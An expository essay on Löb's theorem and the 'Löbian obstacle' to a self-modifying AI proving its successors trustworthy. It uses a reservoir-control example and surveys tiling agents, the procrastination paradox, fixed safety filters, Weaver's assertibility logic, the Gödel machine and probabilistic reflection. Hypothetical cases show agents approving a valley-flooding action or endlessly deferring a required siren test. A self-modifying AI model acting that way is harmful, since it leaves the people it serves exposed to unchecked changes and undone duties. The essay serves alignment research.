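Löb proved his theorem in answer to a question from the logician Leon Henkin, as Ahrenbach (2024) recounts in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. Kurt Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability is provable. Since H is equivalent to □H, T proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it also proves H.

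Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows when X is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T doesn't prove 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, it would therefore also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent theory of this strength can't prove that it is consistent, let alone sound.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose that T proves □X → X, and add to T the axiom that X is false. The enlarged theory then proves that T doesn't prove X. But the enlarged theory is inconsistent exactly when T proves X, so it has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, and therefore T proves X.

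### The obstacle at the reservoir

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this to successors in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which MIRI published in 2013. In the paper, a predecessor agent takes an action only if the theory T proves that the action either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. To respect the Vingean principle, the predecessor reasons about every action the successor might take, without working out which one it will take.

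At the reservoir, the old program's argument would run:

> *Design*: if the replacement takes *a*, then □Safe(*a*).
> *Trust*: if □Safe(*a*), then Safe(*a*).
> *Conclusion*: if the replacement takes *a*, then Safe(*a*).

The design step follows from the replacement's code. By Löb's theorem, T proves the trust step for a given action only if T proves that the action is safe.

Let *z* be the action of pumping more water into a full reservoir. If T proved the trust step for every action, including *z*, it would also prove Safe(*z*). The old program acts on T's proofs, so its rule would permit it to flood the valley, and relying on T would no longer protect against unsafe actions.

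Already having a proof that *z* is unsafe doesn't help the old program. The replacement could then prove Safe(*z*) only if T were inconsistent, and T can prove this. Showing that the replacement will never prove Safe(*z*) is therefore as hard as showing that T is consistent, which T can't do. The old program may be unable to prove that its replacement will never "prove" that pumping into a full reservoir is safe, even if it has itself proved that doing so is dangerous.

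This is the Löbian obstacle, which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes as the inability to establish trust by formally proving that whatever later agents conclude will be true. The obstacle arises even when the replacement is an exact copy of the old program. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* points out that a machine that rewrites its own code can't affirm the soundness even of the reasoning it used before the change. By the same standard, the reservoir program can't justify leaving tomorrow's decisions to its unmodified self.

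### Stronger theories and weaker successors

The missing step can be added as an axiom, but the new axiom covers only proofs in the old theory. Let T₀ be Peano Arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom for each property that arithmetic can express: for every number *n*, if T₀ proves that *n* has the property, then *n* has it. Actions have code numbers, so one of these axioms supplies the missing step for every action. An agent that uses T₁ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₀.

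An agent that uses T₁ still can't approve a successor that uses T₁, because the axioms T₁ adds to T₀ are about proofs in T₀. An axiom that covers the theory it belongs to wouldn't fix this, because that theory would satisfy the assumption of Löb's theorem for every X and would therefore prove every X.

Repeating the construction gives T₂, which justifies trusting T₁, then T₃, and so on. If the reservoir program starts with T₅, its replacement can use T₄, the next T₃, and so on down to T₀, which allows five handovers. The program that uses T₀ can't approve any successor by this argument, not even a copy of itself. A program that rewrites itself every night would need to start with T₃₆₅ to last a year.

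Starting with a theory stronger than every Tₙ doesn't remove the limit. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every Tₙ. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor that uses any Tₙ, but it has to pick a particular one. Even if it picks T₁₀₀₀, only finitely many handovers can follow. The numbering can continue beyond T_ω with larger infinite ("ordinal") numbers, but no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so the handovers still end.

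The successors also lose some mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, often very many, after each cut. The player always wins, whichever heads they cut. Peano Arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove it for all heights. Some programs likewise always finish, but only T₁ can prove that they do. A T₀ successor could not use such a program if its safety depended on the program finishing.

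The loss of proof strength hardly matters for managing a reservoir. The calculations behind a pumping schedule need far less than Peano Arithmetic, and a T₄ replacement might find proofs a million times faster than its T₅ predecessor. The problem is that only a limited number of successive replacements can be approved. Repairs for proof-based agents therefore aim for a chain of successors whose theories do not get weaker.

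### What the obstacle leaves possible

None of this makes the successor unsafe. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then every action that a T₀ replacement proves safe is safe. The program's operators can reach this conclusion because they can reason outside T₀. The old program can't, so it has no way to prove that its replacement is trustworthy.

The old program can also still check any particular proof that the replacement shows it. What it lacks is permission to skip the reading.

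Löb's theorem also leaves open whether the old program can prove, without the trust step, that its replacement takes only safe actions. The proof might rely on some other fact about the replacement's design. People who disagree about how much the obstacle matters mostly disagree about how much such proofs can establish.

### Why not demand a proof for each change?

Someone who verifies software might say that a predecessor should demand a separate safety proof for each modification, and so doesn't need general trust. This would exclude successors that are safe but not provably safe, which seems tolerable. The predecessor also chooses which successors to consider, so it can choose ones that are easy to reason about.

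Suppose the water never rises by more than a metre an hour, and opening the gate with the pump off always stops the rise. The replacement may plan with any forecaster, but its commands pass through a short piece of code that it can't alter. This filter checks the true water level every hour, and if the level is 28 metres or more, it switches the pump off and opens the gate until the next check.

An engineer can verify the filter by dividing the possible water levels into three ranges: below 28 metres, from 28 to 29, and above 29. Water that is below 28 at one check is below 29 at the next. Water between 28 and 29 doesn't rise, because the gate is open. The water can't move from either lower range into the top one between checks, so a reservoir that starts below 28 metres never goes above 29. A computer can check an argument like this completely, because it has only three cases. Engineers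 have verified fairly complex systems by dividing their states in this way.

The proof does not refer to what the replacement can prove, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it. It also covers every later replacement, provided that no replacement can change the filter. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests a similar restriction on which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite.

One reply is that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff already demand a proof for each modification. The obstacle is where that proof will come from when the successor decides for itself what is safe. In the example, the filter decides, so it opens the gate even if the replacement works out one night that 29.5 metres would be safe. Letting the replacement override the filter whenever it has a proof would bring back the trust step.

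In a long chain of successors, the millionth program may rest on design principles that the first has never encountered, so the first can't verify its code in detail. It can only argue that each program will build safe successors because its own builder made sure that it would. That argument requires the first program to trust reasoning about reasoning. Anyone who proposes that a program accept only modifications it has proved safe already relies on such trust. They infer that the modifications are safe because the program has proved them safe, but the program can't make the same inference about its successor.

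The standard for approval also matters. Under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule, the old program can't use the argument above even to approve a faster sorting routine, because it can't show that the rest of its code, which stays the same, will act safely. If it only had to show that the new version would do no worse than the old one, it could do so by proving that both routines give the same output. Under that standard it could approve changes that preserve its behaviour, but not a replacement worth having, because such a replacement will act on proofs that the old program would never have found.

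People manage without proofs, but the usual argument for why a self-modifying system needs them is that errors add up. If a system makes a billion small changes to itself and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, it should expect about 1,000 harmful changes. For a 99% chance of making no harmful changes, it must keep the risk per change to about one in 100 billion. Careful informal reasoning is nowhere near that reliable, but formal proof might be.

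The sceptic can fairly answer that nobody has shown a working system held back by Löb's theorem, and that the successes of program verification are evidence that it doesn't hold systems back. Defenders of the research can reply that nobody can yet write down the kind of general system they have in mind, which is true but isn't evidence for their side. The sceptic seems right about any task where a fixed check can determine what is safe, and that probably covers a good deal of engineering. The obstacle remains when the predecessor wants its successor to judge what is safe.

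### Knowledge and belief

The proof of Löb's theorem uses only the facts about provability listed above, so it works for anything else that obeys the same rules. The difficulty may therefore extend to agents that simply know or believe things, which matters because MIRI doesn't expect real agents to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Ahrenbach tested this on the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents.

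□X can be read as "the agent knows X". Necessitation then means that the agent knows every theorem of the logic, and distribution means that it knows the consequences of what it knows. Inner necessitation, called *positive introspection* in this setting, means that if the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. The most common logic of knowledge, S5, has all of these properties, plus the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. The agent knows this axiom too, so once the language contains sentences like L, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every statement, true or false.

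Ahrenbach calls this a "crash" and finds it in three other systems: Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, Kraus and Lehmann's combined logic of knowledge and belief, and KD45, the standard logic of belief. KD45 is the most surprising of these, since it allows the agent to have false beliefs and requires only that it never believe a contradiction. But the agent also believes this axiom, and Löb's theorem then implies that it believes a contradiction.

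In their usual form, which has no sentences like L, all of these logics are consistent. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humanlike agents has to include such sentences because people can think about them. That seems reasonable. The further argument that game theorists already use self-reference to define common knowledge is weaker. Something is common knowledge if it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge. This definition is circular, but S5 remains consistent when it is added, because the definition doesn't put its own truth on the "if" side of a conditional the way L does.

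Ahrenbach's paper relaxes the axioms and proposes two systems that avoid the crash. It keeps the axiom that knowledge is true, on the grounds that giving it up would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. Dropping positive introspection alone wouldn't save S5, as an older puzzle called the paradox of the knower shows. Let D be the sentence "the agent knows that D is false". If D were true, the agent would know that D is false, and then D would be false. So D is false. By necessitation the agent knows this, which makes D true. The argument uses only necessitation and the axiom that knowledge is true, so a logic that allows sentences like D can't keep both in full.

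### Searches that stop

Real programs also stop searching at some point, whereas □X covers proofs of any length. Suppose the replacement considers only proofs of up to 1,000 characters. T can prove that these are trustworthy by checking every string up to that length, confirming the conclusion of each valid proof and ruling out the rest. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ such strings, so this proof is too long to write out. A single short argument covering every length limit would be far more useful, but Critch found that Löb's theorem applies there too.

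Write □ₖX for "T proves X in at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Critch's theorem is:

> If T proves that □_{f(k)} *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*, then T proves *p*(*k*) for all *k* beyond some number.

The length limit *f*(*k*) has to grow with *k*, but not very fast. Critch expects that for realistic proof software it only has to outgrow the logarithm of *k*. The square root of *k* would be enough, since when *k* is a million, its square root is 1,000 and its base-2 logarithm is about 20. The proof uses the same steps as the one above, with a limited number of characters for each. The self-referring sentence becomes "if T proves this sentence within a certain length, then *p*(*k*)", and for large enough *k* all the steps together fit within *f*(*k*).

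In the reservoir example, let *p*(*k*) be Safe(*z*) for every *k*. If T proved that its proofs about *z* could be trusted at every length limit, it would also prove that pumping into a full reservoir is safe. Limiting the search therefore doesn't give the old program a general argument for trust.

The same theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Critch considers a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, of at most *k* characters, that the opponent will cooperate. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each program must find a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates, so one would expect both searches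 to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none at first gave the right answer with a valid argument.

FairBot and its copy cooperate if *k* is large enough. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If there is a short enough proof of *p*(*k*), FairBot finds it and cooperates, so *p*(*k*) is true. T can prove this conditional from FairBot's code, so by the bounded theorem T also proves *p*(*k*).

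A proof that FairBot will cooperate causes it to cooperate, but a proof that pumping is safe doesn't change how much water the reservoir can hold. The old program therefore has nothing in the code from which to derive the trust step.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since formalised this kind of reasoning in Lean 4, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. Their paper, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specifies a concrete proof system for programs that read each other's code. Some outcomes depend on open questions about how long certain proofs must be, and they state this dependence explicitly in the verified theorem. They assume throughout that the proof system is sound. They can do this because they reason about the programs from outside, but by Löb's theorem a program that reasons only within that system can't prove that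 the system is sound.

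## Can agents that act on proofs get round the obstacle?

The most direct way to remove the Löbian obstacle is to let the program assume that its successor's proofs are correct, but then it can approve too much. Suppose the reservoir's operators want the program to press a button once, at any time, to test the flood siren. Every hour it either presses the button or waits, and if it waits, the same code chooses again an hour later.

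In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) build such an agent from three parts. A *fallback policy* supplies a default action, here pressing the button. A *suggester*, which nobody has to trust, may propose an alternative with a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. A *verifier* checks the proof, and the agent follows the suggestion only if the proof is valid.

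Let the outcome be worth 1 if the program ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. Add an axiom that whatever the next version proves is true. The suggester can now propose waiting and offer this proof:

1. If this version waits, the next version will either press the button or wait.
2. If the next version presses, waiting now is worth 1.
3. If the next version waits, it has a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing, which is worth 1. Its proofs are correct, so waiting is worth 1 in this case too.
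4. Either way, waiting now is as good as pressing now.

The verifier finds no mistake, so the program waits. An hour later the suggester offers the same proof and the program waits again. It never presses the button, although at every hour it has a proof that it will. This is the *procrastination paradox*. It comes from step 3, where each version relies on the next version's proof, which relies on the one after that, and no version ever has to press the button.

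A deadline would fix the siren test, because the last version would have no later version to rely on. But the program would still have the axiom, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove anything.

Without the axiom, step 3 fails, so the suggester has no proof to offer and the program presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, solves the procrastination paradox. A repair has to let the predecessor trust its successor enough to hand over control, but not so much that a chain of versions can prove that a result will happen when none of them brings it about.

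### Theories that trust the next theory

The theories T₅, T₄ and so on in the previous section run out because each can trust only a weaker one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents reverses the numbering. In its sequence, which can be called U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, each theory trusts the next, so there is no last handover.

The simplest version of this idea fails. Let each Uₙ be Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. Adding 1 to every index in a U₀ proof turns it into a U₁ proof, and U₀ can prove this. U₀ can then prove that if U₀ proves an action is safe, U₁ proves it too, and so the action is safe. U₀ therefore proves that its own proofs can be trusted, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

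Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this argument by adding a condition to the axiom. Uₙ trusts Uₙ₊₁ only if the number *n* is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Nearly all mathematicians expect that no such proof exists, in which case the condition holds for every *n*. One can prove the condition in Peano Arithmetic for any particular number, such as 7, by checking what the number encodes, so U₇ trusts U₈. But Peano Arithmetic can't prove the condition for all numbers at once, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. The argument about raising every index needs the condition for all numbers, so it no longer works.

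The resulting theories are consistent if ZFC is, and all of them are at least as strong as Peano Arithmetic, but they prove false statements. U₀ proves that if the condition held for every number, U₀ would be able to trust itself, with disastrous results. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some number, and hence that ZFC is inconsistent.

No cleverer condition would avoid this kind of error. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if an infinite sequence of theories extends Peano Arithmetic and each theory proves the next one sound, then all of them are unsound. The siren test shows why. Let version *n* use Uₙ, the *n*th theory in the sequence, and wait whenever Uₙ proves that a later version will press the button. Uₙ can prove that version *n* + 1 will either press or have a proof in Uₙ₊₁ that a still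 later version will. Since Uₙ proves Uₙ₊₁ sound, it also proves that some later version presses. This holds for every *n*, so every version waits, and every theory in the sequence has proved something false.

Formally, this result is about *models*, structures in which all of a theory's axioms hold. The intended model of arithmetic contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Nonstandard* models also contain extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones. The theories in these sequences have only nonstandard models. "The program presses the button at some hour" can hold in such a model because that hour comes after every hour that will ever occur.

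### Trusting only claims that something never happens

If no sound sequence can have full trust, we can ask for less. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a construction that Fallenstein worked out with Paul Christiano. Each theory Vₙ is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Vₙ₊₁ is *consistent*, under the same condition about ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound.

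Consistency is enough to justify trust in V₁'s proofs that a disaster never happens, provided a computer can in principle calculate what happens at the reservoir. Suppose V₁ proves that water never goes over the wall, but water does go over at hour 300. V₁ can then reproduce the calculation up to hour 300 and prove that the water went over, which contradicts its first proof. Since V₀ has proved that V₁ is consistent, it can rule this out and conclude that the water never goes over. The same holds for any property that a computer can check one hour at a time, and Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example.

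The siren test isn't a claim of this kind. If V₁ wrongly proved that the program will press the button at some hour, no calculation could expose the mistake, because the press could always lie further ahead. Consistency therefore doesn't support step 3 of the paradox, and the program has no licence to wait. (The unsound theories of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff are also consistent, so they too are right whenever they prove that something never happens. Their errors threaten the siren test more than the wall.)

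Later theories in Fallenstein's sequence get weaker. V₀ proves everything that V₁ proves and also that V₁ is consistent, which V₁ can't prove. But the loss is smaller than with T₅ and its successors. Logicians measure the overall strength of a theory by assigning it an ordinal. These ordinals never rise along the sequence, and since ordinals can't fall forever, they must all be equal from some point on. A program that starts at that point can approve a chain of successors of any length without losing strength by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that the strength is the same as Peano Arithmetic's from the start, but hadn't had time to check.

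Many goals are about getting a good total result, not just avoiding disaster. Fallenstein and Soares sketch how to handle such goals by *discounting*, which means giving later rewards less weight. Suppose each hour's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The weights add up to 2, and those after the first ten hours add up to only about 0.002. If a plan's total were 0.01 lower than the fallback's, the first ten hours would be enough to show it, because even perfect rewards afterwards couldn't close the gap. A finite calculation would therefore expose a false claim that a plan is at least as good as the fallback, just as it would expose a false claim that the water never goes over the wall. An agent that uses Vₙ can trust a successor's proofs of such claims, as long as the weights and rewards are fractions that a computer can calculate.

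This covers much of what a reservoir needs. It doesn't cover goals that someone must achieve eventually but can delay without loss, though operators who care about such a goal can usually set a deadline.

### One theory with an unknown number

*Parametric polymorphism*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. It adds to arithmetic a symbol κ (kappa) that stands for some whole number, without saying which. The trust axiom becomes:

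> If κ is greater than 0, then whatever this theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

The axiom can't lead to a contradiction, although it looks circular. When κ is 0, the axiom has no effect, so everything the theory proves is true for 0. When κ is 1, the axiom requires only that the theory's theorems be true for 0, which has just been shown. The same reasoning extends to 2 and every later whole number. The theorems are therefore true for every ordinary value of κ, and the argument doesn't need any numbers beyond the ordinary ones.

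An agent that uses this theory acts only if it has proved that its action keeps the reservoir safe for the next κ hours. Suppose κ is 10 and the handover takes an hour, during which the old program can see that nothing will go wrong. The replacement acts on proofs that its actions are safe for κ hours, but the old program can rely on these proofs for only κ − 1 hours, or 9. Adding the hour of the handover gives the 10 hours of safety that the old program had to prove. The replacement can approve its own replacement in the same way.

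The program also passes the siren test if it has to prove that it will press the button within κ hours. The theory can't prove that κ is greater than 0, and if κ were 0, waiting even an hour would be too long. The program therefore can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button at once.

It is much less clear what κ would mean to the agent. A program that keeps the valley dry for κ hours isn't planning for any specific length of time, such as a day or a century. People looking at the theory from outside can see that κ could be as large as they like, so the program's plans are good for any length of time. The program can't draw this conclusion, and it would be odd to give a real decision-maker a planning horizon it can never learn anything about.

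In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented related ideas in HOL4, a theorem prover that checks every step of a proof in higher-order logic. By assuming that a certain extremely large infinite set exists, they built a model of the logic inside the logic itself and derived the step from "X is provable" to "X". This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem because the proofs they trust may not use the added assumption. With an infinite series of such assumptions, they extended the method to "model polymorphism", a technique meant for verifying systems that replace themselves. So a computer can check every step of such reasoning, but the software only proves theorems and doesn't run or replace any system.

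### Acting on what is assertible

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) changes what an agent must establish before it acts. Weaver adds to arithmetic a way to say that a statement X is *assertible*, written W(X), meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The axioms let us infer W(X) from X, but not X from W(X). Weaver regards a general guarantee that every assertible statement is true as circular, because it would also cover justifications that used the guarantee. For the same reason, the logic doesn't assume that a statement about assertibility must be either true or false.

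These restrictions prevent sentences that refer to themselves from producing a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, the axiom would make it assertible, which is what L denies, so L is false. With a rule leading from W(L) back to L, one could also show that L isn't assertible, which is what L says, so L would be both true and false. Weaver's system has no such rule, so the argument stops at the conclusion that L is false.

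The system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the conclusion is W(X), meaning "X is assertible", and not X itself. Weaver then adds a rule for agents that if proving X would license an action, proving W(X) licenses it too.

Suppose the old program keeps control of the gate and uses a faster program only to search for proofs. When the faster program reports a proof of Safe(*a*), the old program can conclude W(Safe(*a*)) and act without reading the proof. The rule also helps when the old program has shown that, for each hour, it could prove that hour safe. Ordinary arithmetic doesn't always let it conclude that every hour is safe, but Weaver's system lets it conclude that the statement "every hour is safe" is assertible, and it can act on that.

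The program still hasn't proved that its action is safe, but its designers have decided that an assertible claim of safety is good enough. They have a decent reason, since Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on for any number of repetitions. That proof comes from outside the system, so calling this full self-trust would be misleading, but the approach removes a great deal of pointless checking.

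A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve, because the predecessor must accept its decisions before they are made. Weaver's solution requires each agent to prove that its action makes the goal assertible many times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). The first agent needs κ₁ repetitions, its successor needs κ₂, and so on, with each number exactly one more than the next. The predecessor knows that whatever its successor proves is assertible, which adds one repetition to the successor's κ₂ and gives the κ₁ that the predecessor needs.

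An endless sequence in which each term is one less than the last cannot start from an ordinary number, because it would eventually reach zero. The system avoids contradiction only because any single proof uses finitely many of these numbers, which can be given ordinary values such as 10, 9 and 8. Weaver calls Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but says that they have "a nonstandard flavor", and admits that this one does too. Weaver thinks this is probably unavoidable without a fundamental change to the problem.

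The siren test supports that judgement. Weaver's criterion allows every agent in the chain to build the next one without pressing the button, since each can show that its successor's action will make the goal assertible often enough. The arrangement with the assistant avoids this flaw, but the old program must still control every action.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, is the best-known design for a program that improves itself by proof. It works on its ordinary tasks while a proof searcher looks for a proof that some rewrite of its code would be useful. A formal utility function defines "useful" and accounts for expected future rewards and computing time. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may change any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

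Suppose the machine considers a new searcher that finds the same proofs in half the time. The value of this speedup depends on what the machine will do with the proofs. It will make good rewrites sooner if the proofs are correct, but it may make a disastrous rewrite sooner if the theory is inconsistent. To show that the faster searcher is an improvement, the machine therefore needs some assurance that rewrites it later proves useful really will be useful, which is the same trust step as before.

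Fallenstein and Soares reach the same conclusion by treating the Gödel machine as a version of their own agent. The machine's fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine, which they count as rewriting itself into an identical copy. It can't prove that a new machine with the same theory is consistent. It could avoid this problem by moving only to weaker theories, but they consider that undesirable.

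They also find that the machine can't prove that any particular rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged. Such a proof needs an upper limit on how well carrying on could turn out. But the machine can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case the unchanged machine might one day "prove" that some arbitrary rewrite is useful and make it, and that rewrite might happen to be the best one possible.

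A Gödel machine is likely to reject improvements that its designers can see are sound, and so remain unchanged. None of this makes it dangerous. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code to do better on programming tasks. Despite its name, the agent relies on test results instead of proofs.

### What the repairs take for granted

The constructions that allow endless handovers set a modest standard. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents need a proof that an action achieves the goal, and Fallenstein and Soares's agent needs a proof that it does at least as well as the fallback. If the fallback at the reservoir is to switch off the pump and open the gate, a replacement that stores one extra bucket of water passes. This standard is sensible for preventing floods, but it gives the program no reason to prefer an excellent replacement to a barely adequate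 one. Requiring the best action would mean proving how every alternative would turn out, and the Gödel machine cannot get the proof it needs about even one.

All of these agents also start with a goal written in a formal language. Fallenstein and Soares define the expected utility of every action for their agent in the language of set theory. The agent never has to calculate these values, but the definition must describe how a pumping schedule affects the river, the wall and the people in the valley. In an interview with Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Ramana Kumar said that "safe" has meaning only relative to the values of a system's users and beneficiaries. Researchers can mostly study self-reference without specifying those values, but a predecessor needs them specified before it hands over a real reservoir.

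Systems that learn from data only partly fit the scheme. A neural network could serve as the suggester, since nobody has to trust the suggester. But it would have to produce formal proofs about the reservoir, and the predecessor must be able to establish from the successor's code that the successor acts only on valid proofs or on its fallback. If the network itself makes the decisions, the successor's code consists mostly of learned numbers and contains no explicit rule for when it may open the gate.

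Fallenstein and Soares defend the work on proof-based agents by arguing that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that similar problems are likely to appear in agents that don't use proofs. They already had one example of such a problem. Christiano and colleagues had designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements instead of proving them, partly to escape the Löbian obstacle, but it was still subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

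## Can an agent trust its future beliefs if it reasons with probabilities?

The Löbian obstacle concerns proof, but most agents act on evidence much weaker than proof. Suppose the reservoir program assigns each statement a probability and opens the gate when the probability of an overflow is too high. It then needs only some assurance that when its replacement is 99% sure an action is safe, the action very probably is safe. It doesn't have to establish that whatever the replacement proves is true. Whether it can have that assurance depends on how much of Löb's theorem still holds when probability replaces provability.

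### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Write P('X') for the probability that the program gives to X, and suppose that its language can describe P. Reading □X as "P('X') is at least 0.99" turns Löb's theorem into:

> If the program proves "if P('X') ≥ 0.99, then X", it also proves X.

This statement is false for any consistent program that meets two conditions. First, the program can prove that P('X') and P('not X') add up to 1. Second, whenever it proves a statement, it can also prove that it gives that statement a probability above 0.99, or above any other threshold below 1.

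Let X be "0 = 1". The program proves that 0 isn't 1, so it can prove that it assigns "0 ≠ 1" a probability above 0.99 and therefore assigns "0 = 1" a probability below 0.01. This proves that "P('0 = 1') ≥ 0.99" is false. A conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the program has proved the trust step for "0 = 1" without proving that 0 = 1.

The proof-based program at the reservoir could prove that pumping into a full reservoir was dangerous and still be unable to rule out that its replacement would "prove" it safe. A program that reasons with probabilities doesn't have this problem when it reasons about itself. Once it has proved the action dangerous, it can also prove that it gives "safe" a probability below 1%, because its probabilities for "safe" and "dangerous" must add up to 1. Provability has no such rule, since an inconsistent theory proves both a statement and its negation.

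When an agent reasons with probabilities, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at inner necessitation, the step from □L to □□L. The self-referring sentence L is now "if P('L') ≥ 0.99, then X". A program that gives L a probability of 0.99 may be certain only that this probability is above 0.989. Because of this imprecision, the proof reaches only "if P('L') ≥ 0.991, then X", which isn't quite L. The proof fails even if this gap is made arbitrarily small.

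This removes an argument that trust is impossible, but it doesn't show that trust is possible. No consistent program of this kind can prove "if P('X') ≥ 0.99, then X" for *every* X. Suppose one could, and let X be the sentence "P('X') is below 0.99". If P('X') were at least 0.99, X would be true by the trust step, so P('X') would be below 0.99. P('X') must therefore be below 0.99. That is X itself, so the program has proved X. It must then also prove that P('X') is above 0.99, which is a contradiction.

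I doubt that an agent loses much by being unable to say that all its future beliefs are true. About one in a hundred beliefs held with 99% probability should be wrong, so a program that declared them all true would be overconfident even without self-reference. A predecessor needs evidence that the probabilities assigned to the later beliefs are justified.

### A probability that describes itself

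The argument so far assumes that a program can have a P that describes itself, which isn't obvious. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no consistent language of this strength can define its own truth, because it could then express the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). A similar paradox arises for probabilities. Let G be the sentence "P('G') is below 0.3". If the program knew its own probabilities exactly, a value below 0.3 would make it certain of G, so P('G') would have to be 1. Any other value would make it certain that G is false, so P('G') would have to be 0. Both cases contradict the value the program started with.

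Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round this in 2013, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their P knows its own values to within any margin, but not exactly. For all fractions *a* and *b*:

$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < P(\text{'}\varphi\text{'}) < b\big) = 1$$

Suppose P gave G a probability of 0.2. By the rule, P would then be certain that G's probability lies between 0.1 and 0.3. This implies G, so P would have to give G a probability of 1. A value of 0.4 fails in the same way. If the value is exactly 0.3, the rule makes P certain that it lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and likewise for every narrower range around 0.3, but doesn't make P certain whether it is below 0.3. P can therefore give a 30% chance to the value being just below 0.3, and that is the right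 probability for G. A fixed-point theorem shows that some P satisfies the rule for all sentences at once.

No program can compute this P, even roughly. Suppose a program could calculate P to within 0.1. We could then write another program, D, that uses it to estimate the probability of "D prints 1", then prints 0 if the estimate is above one half and 1 otherwise. D always finishes, so arithmetic proves what it prints, and P gives probability 1 to everything that arithmetic proves. P therefore gives probability 1 to D's actual output, which contradicts the fact that D prints whichever output is less likely under P.

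*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result, warns that the Löbian obstacle was still unresolved. Resolving it would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. A commenter there made the related objection that nobody had shown the assignment of probabilities to be definable in the language, and that the rule has no real effect if it isn't.

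### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides a computable method by dropping the requirement that probabilities be coherent at every moment. A *logical inductor* assigns a probability to each mathematical statement and revises it every day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another, and the inductor is designed to predict them before they are proved.

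The probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents is a probability of 0.6. The traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell, and each must run in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for efficiency. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

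Suppose on day *n* the reservoir program asks whether schedule number *n* overflows in a detailed simulation that would take years to run. Each question is a mathematical one about what a computation will output. If every schedule is safe and the market keeps pricing "safe" at 60 cents, a trader can buy a share, wait for the proof, make a 40-cent profit and repeat forever. Prices that allow this violate the criterion. More sophisticated traders force the price towards $1 well before the proofs arrive, if an efficient program can list the questions. Where no efficient program can find a pattern, the price settles at the observed frequency. For instance, a claim that some distant digit of π is a 7 ends up at about 10 cents.

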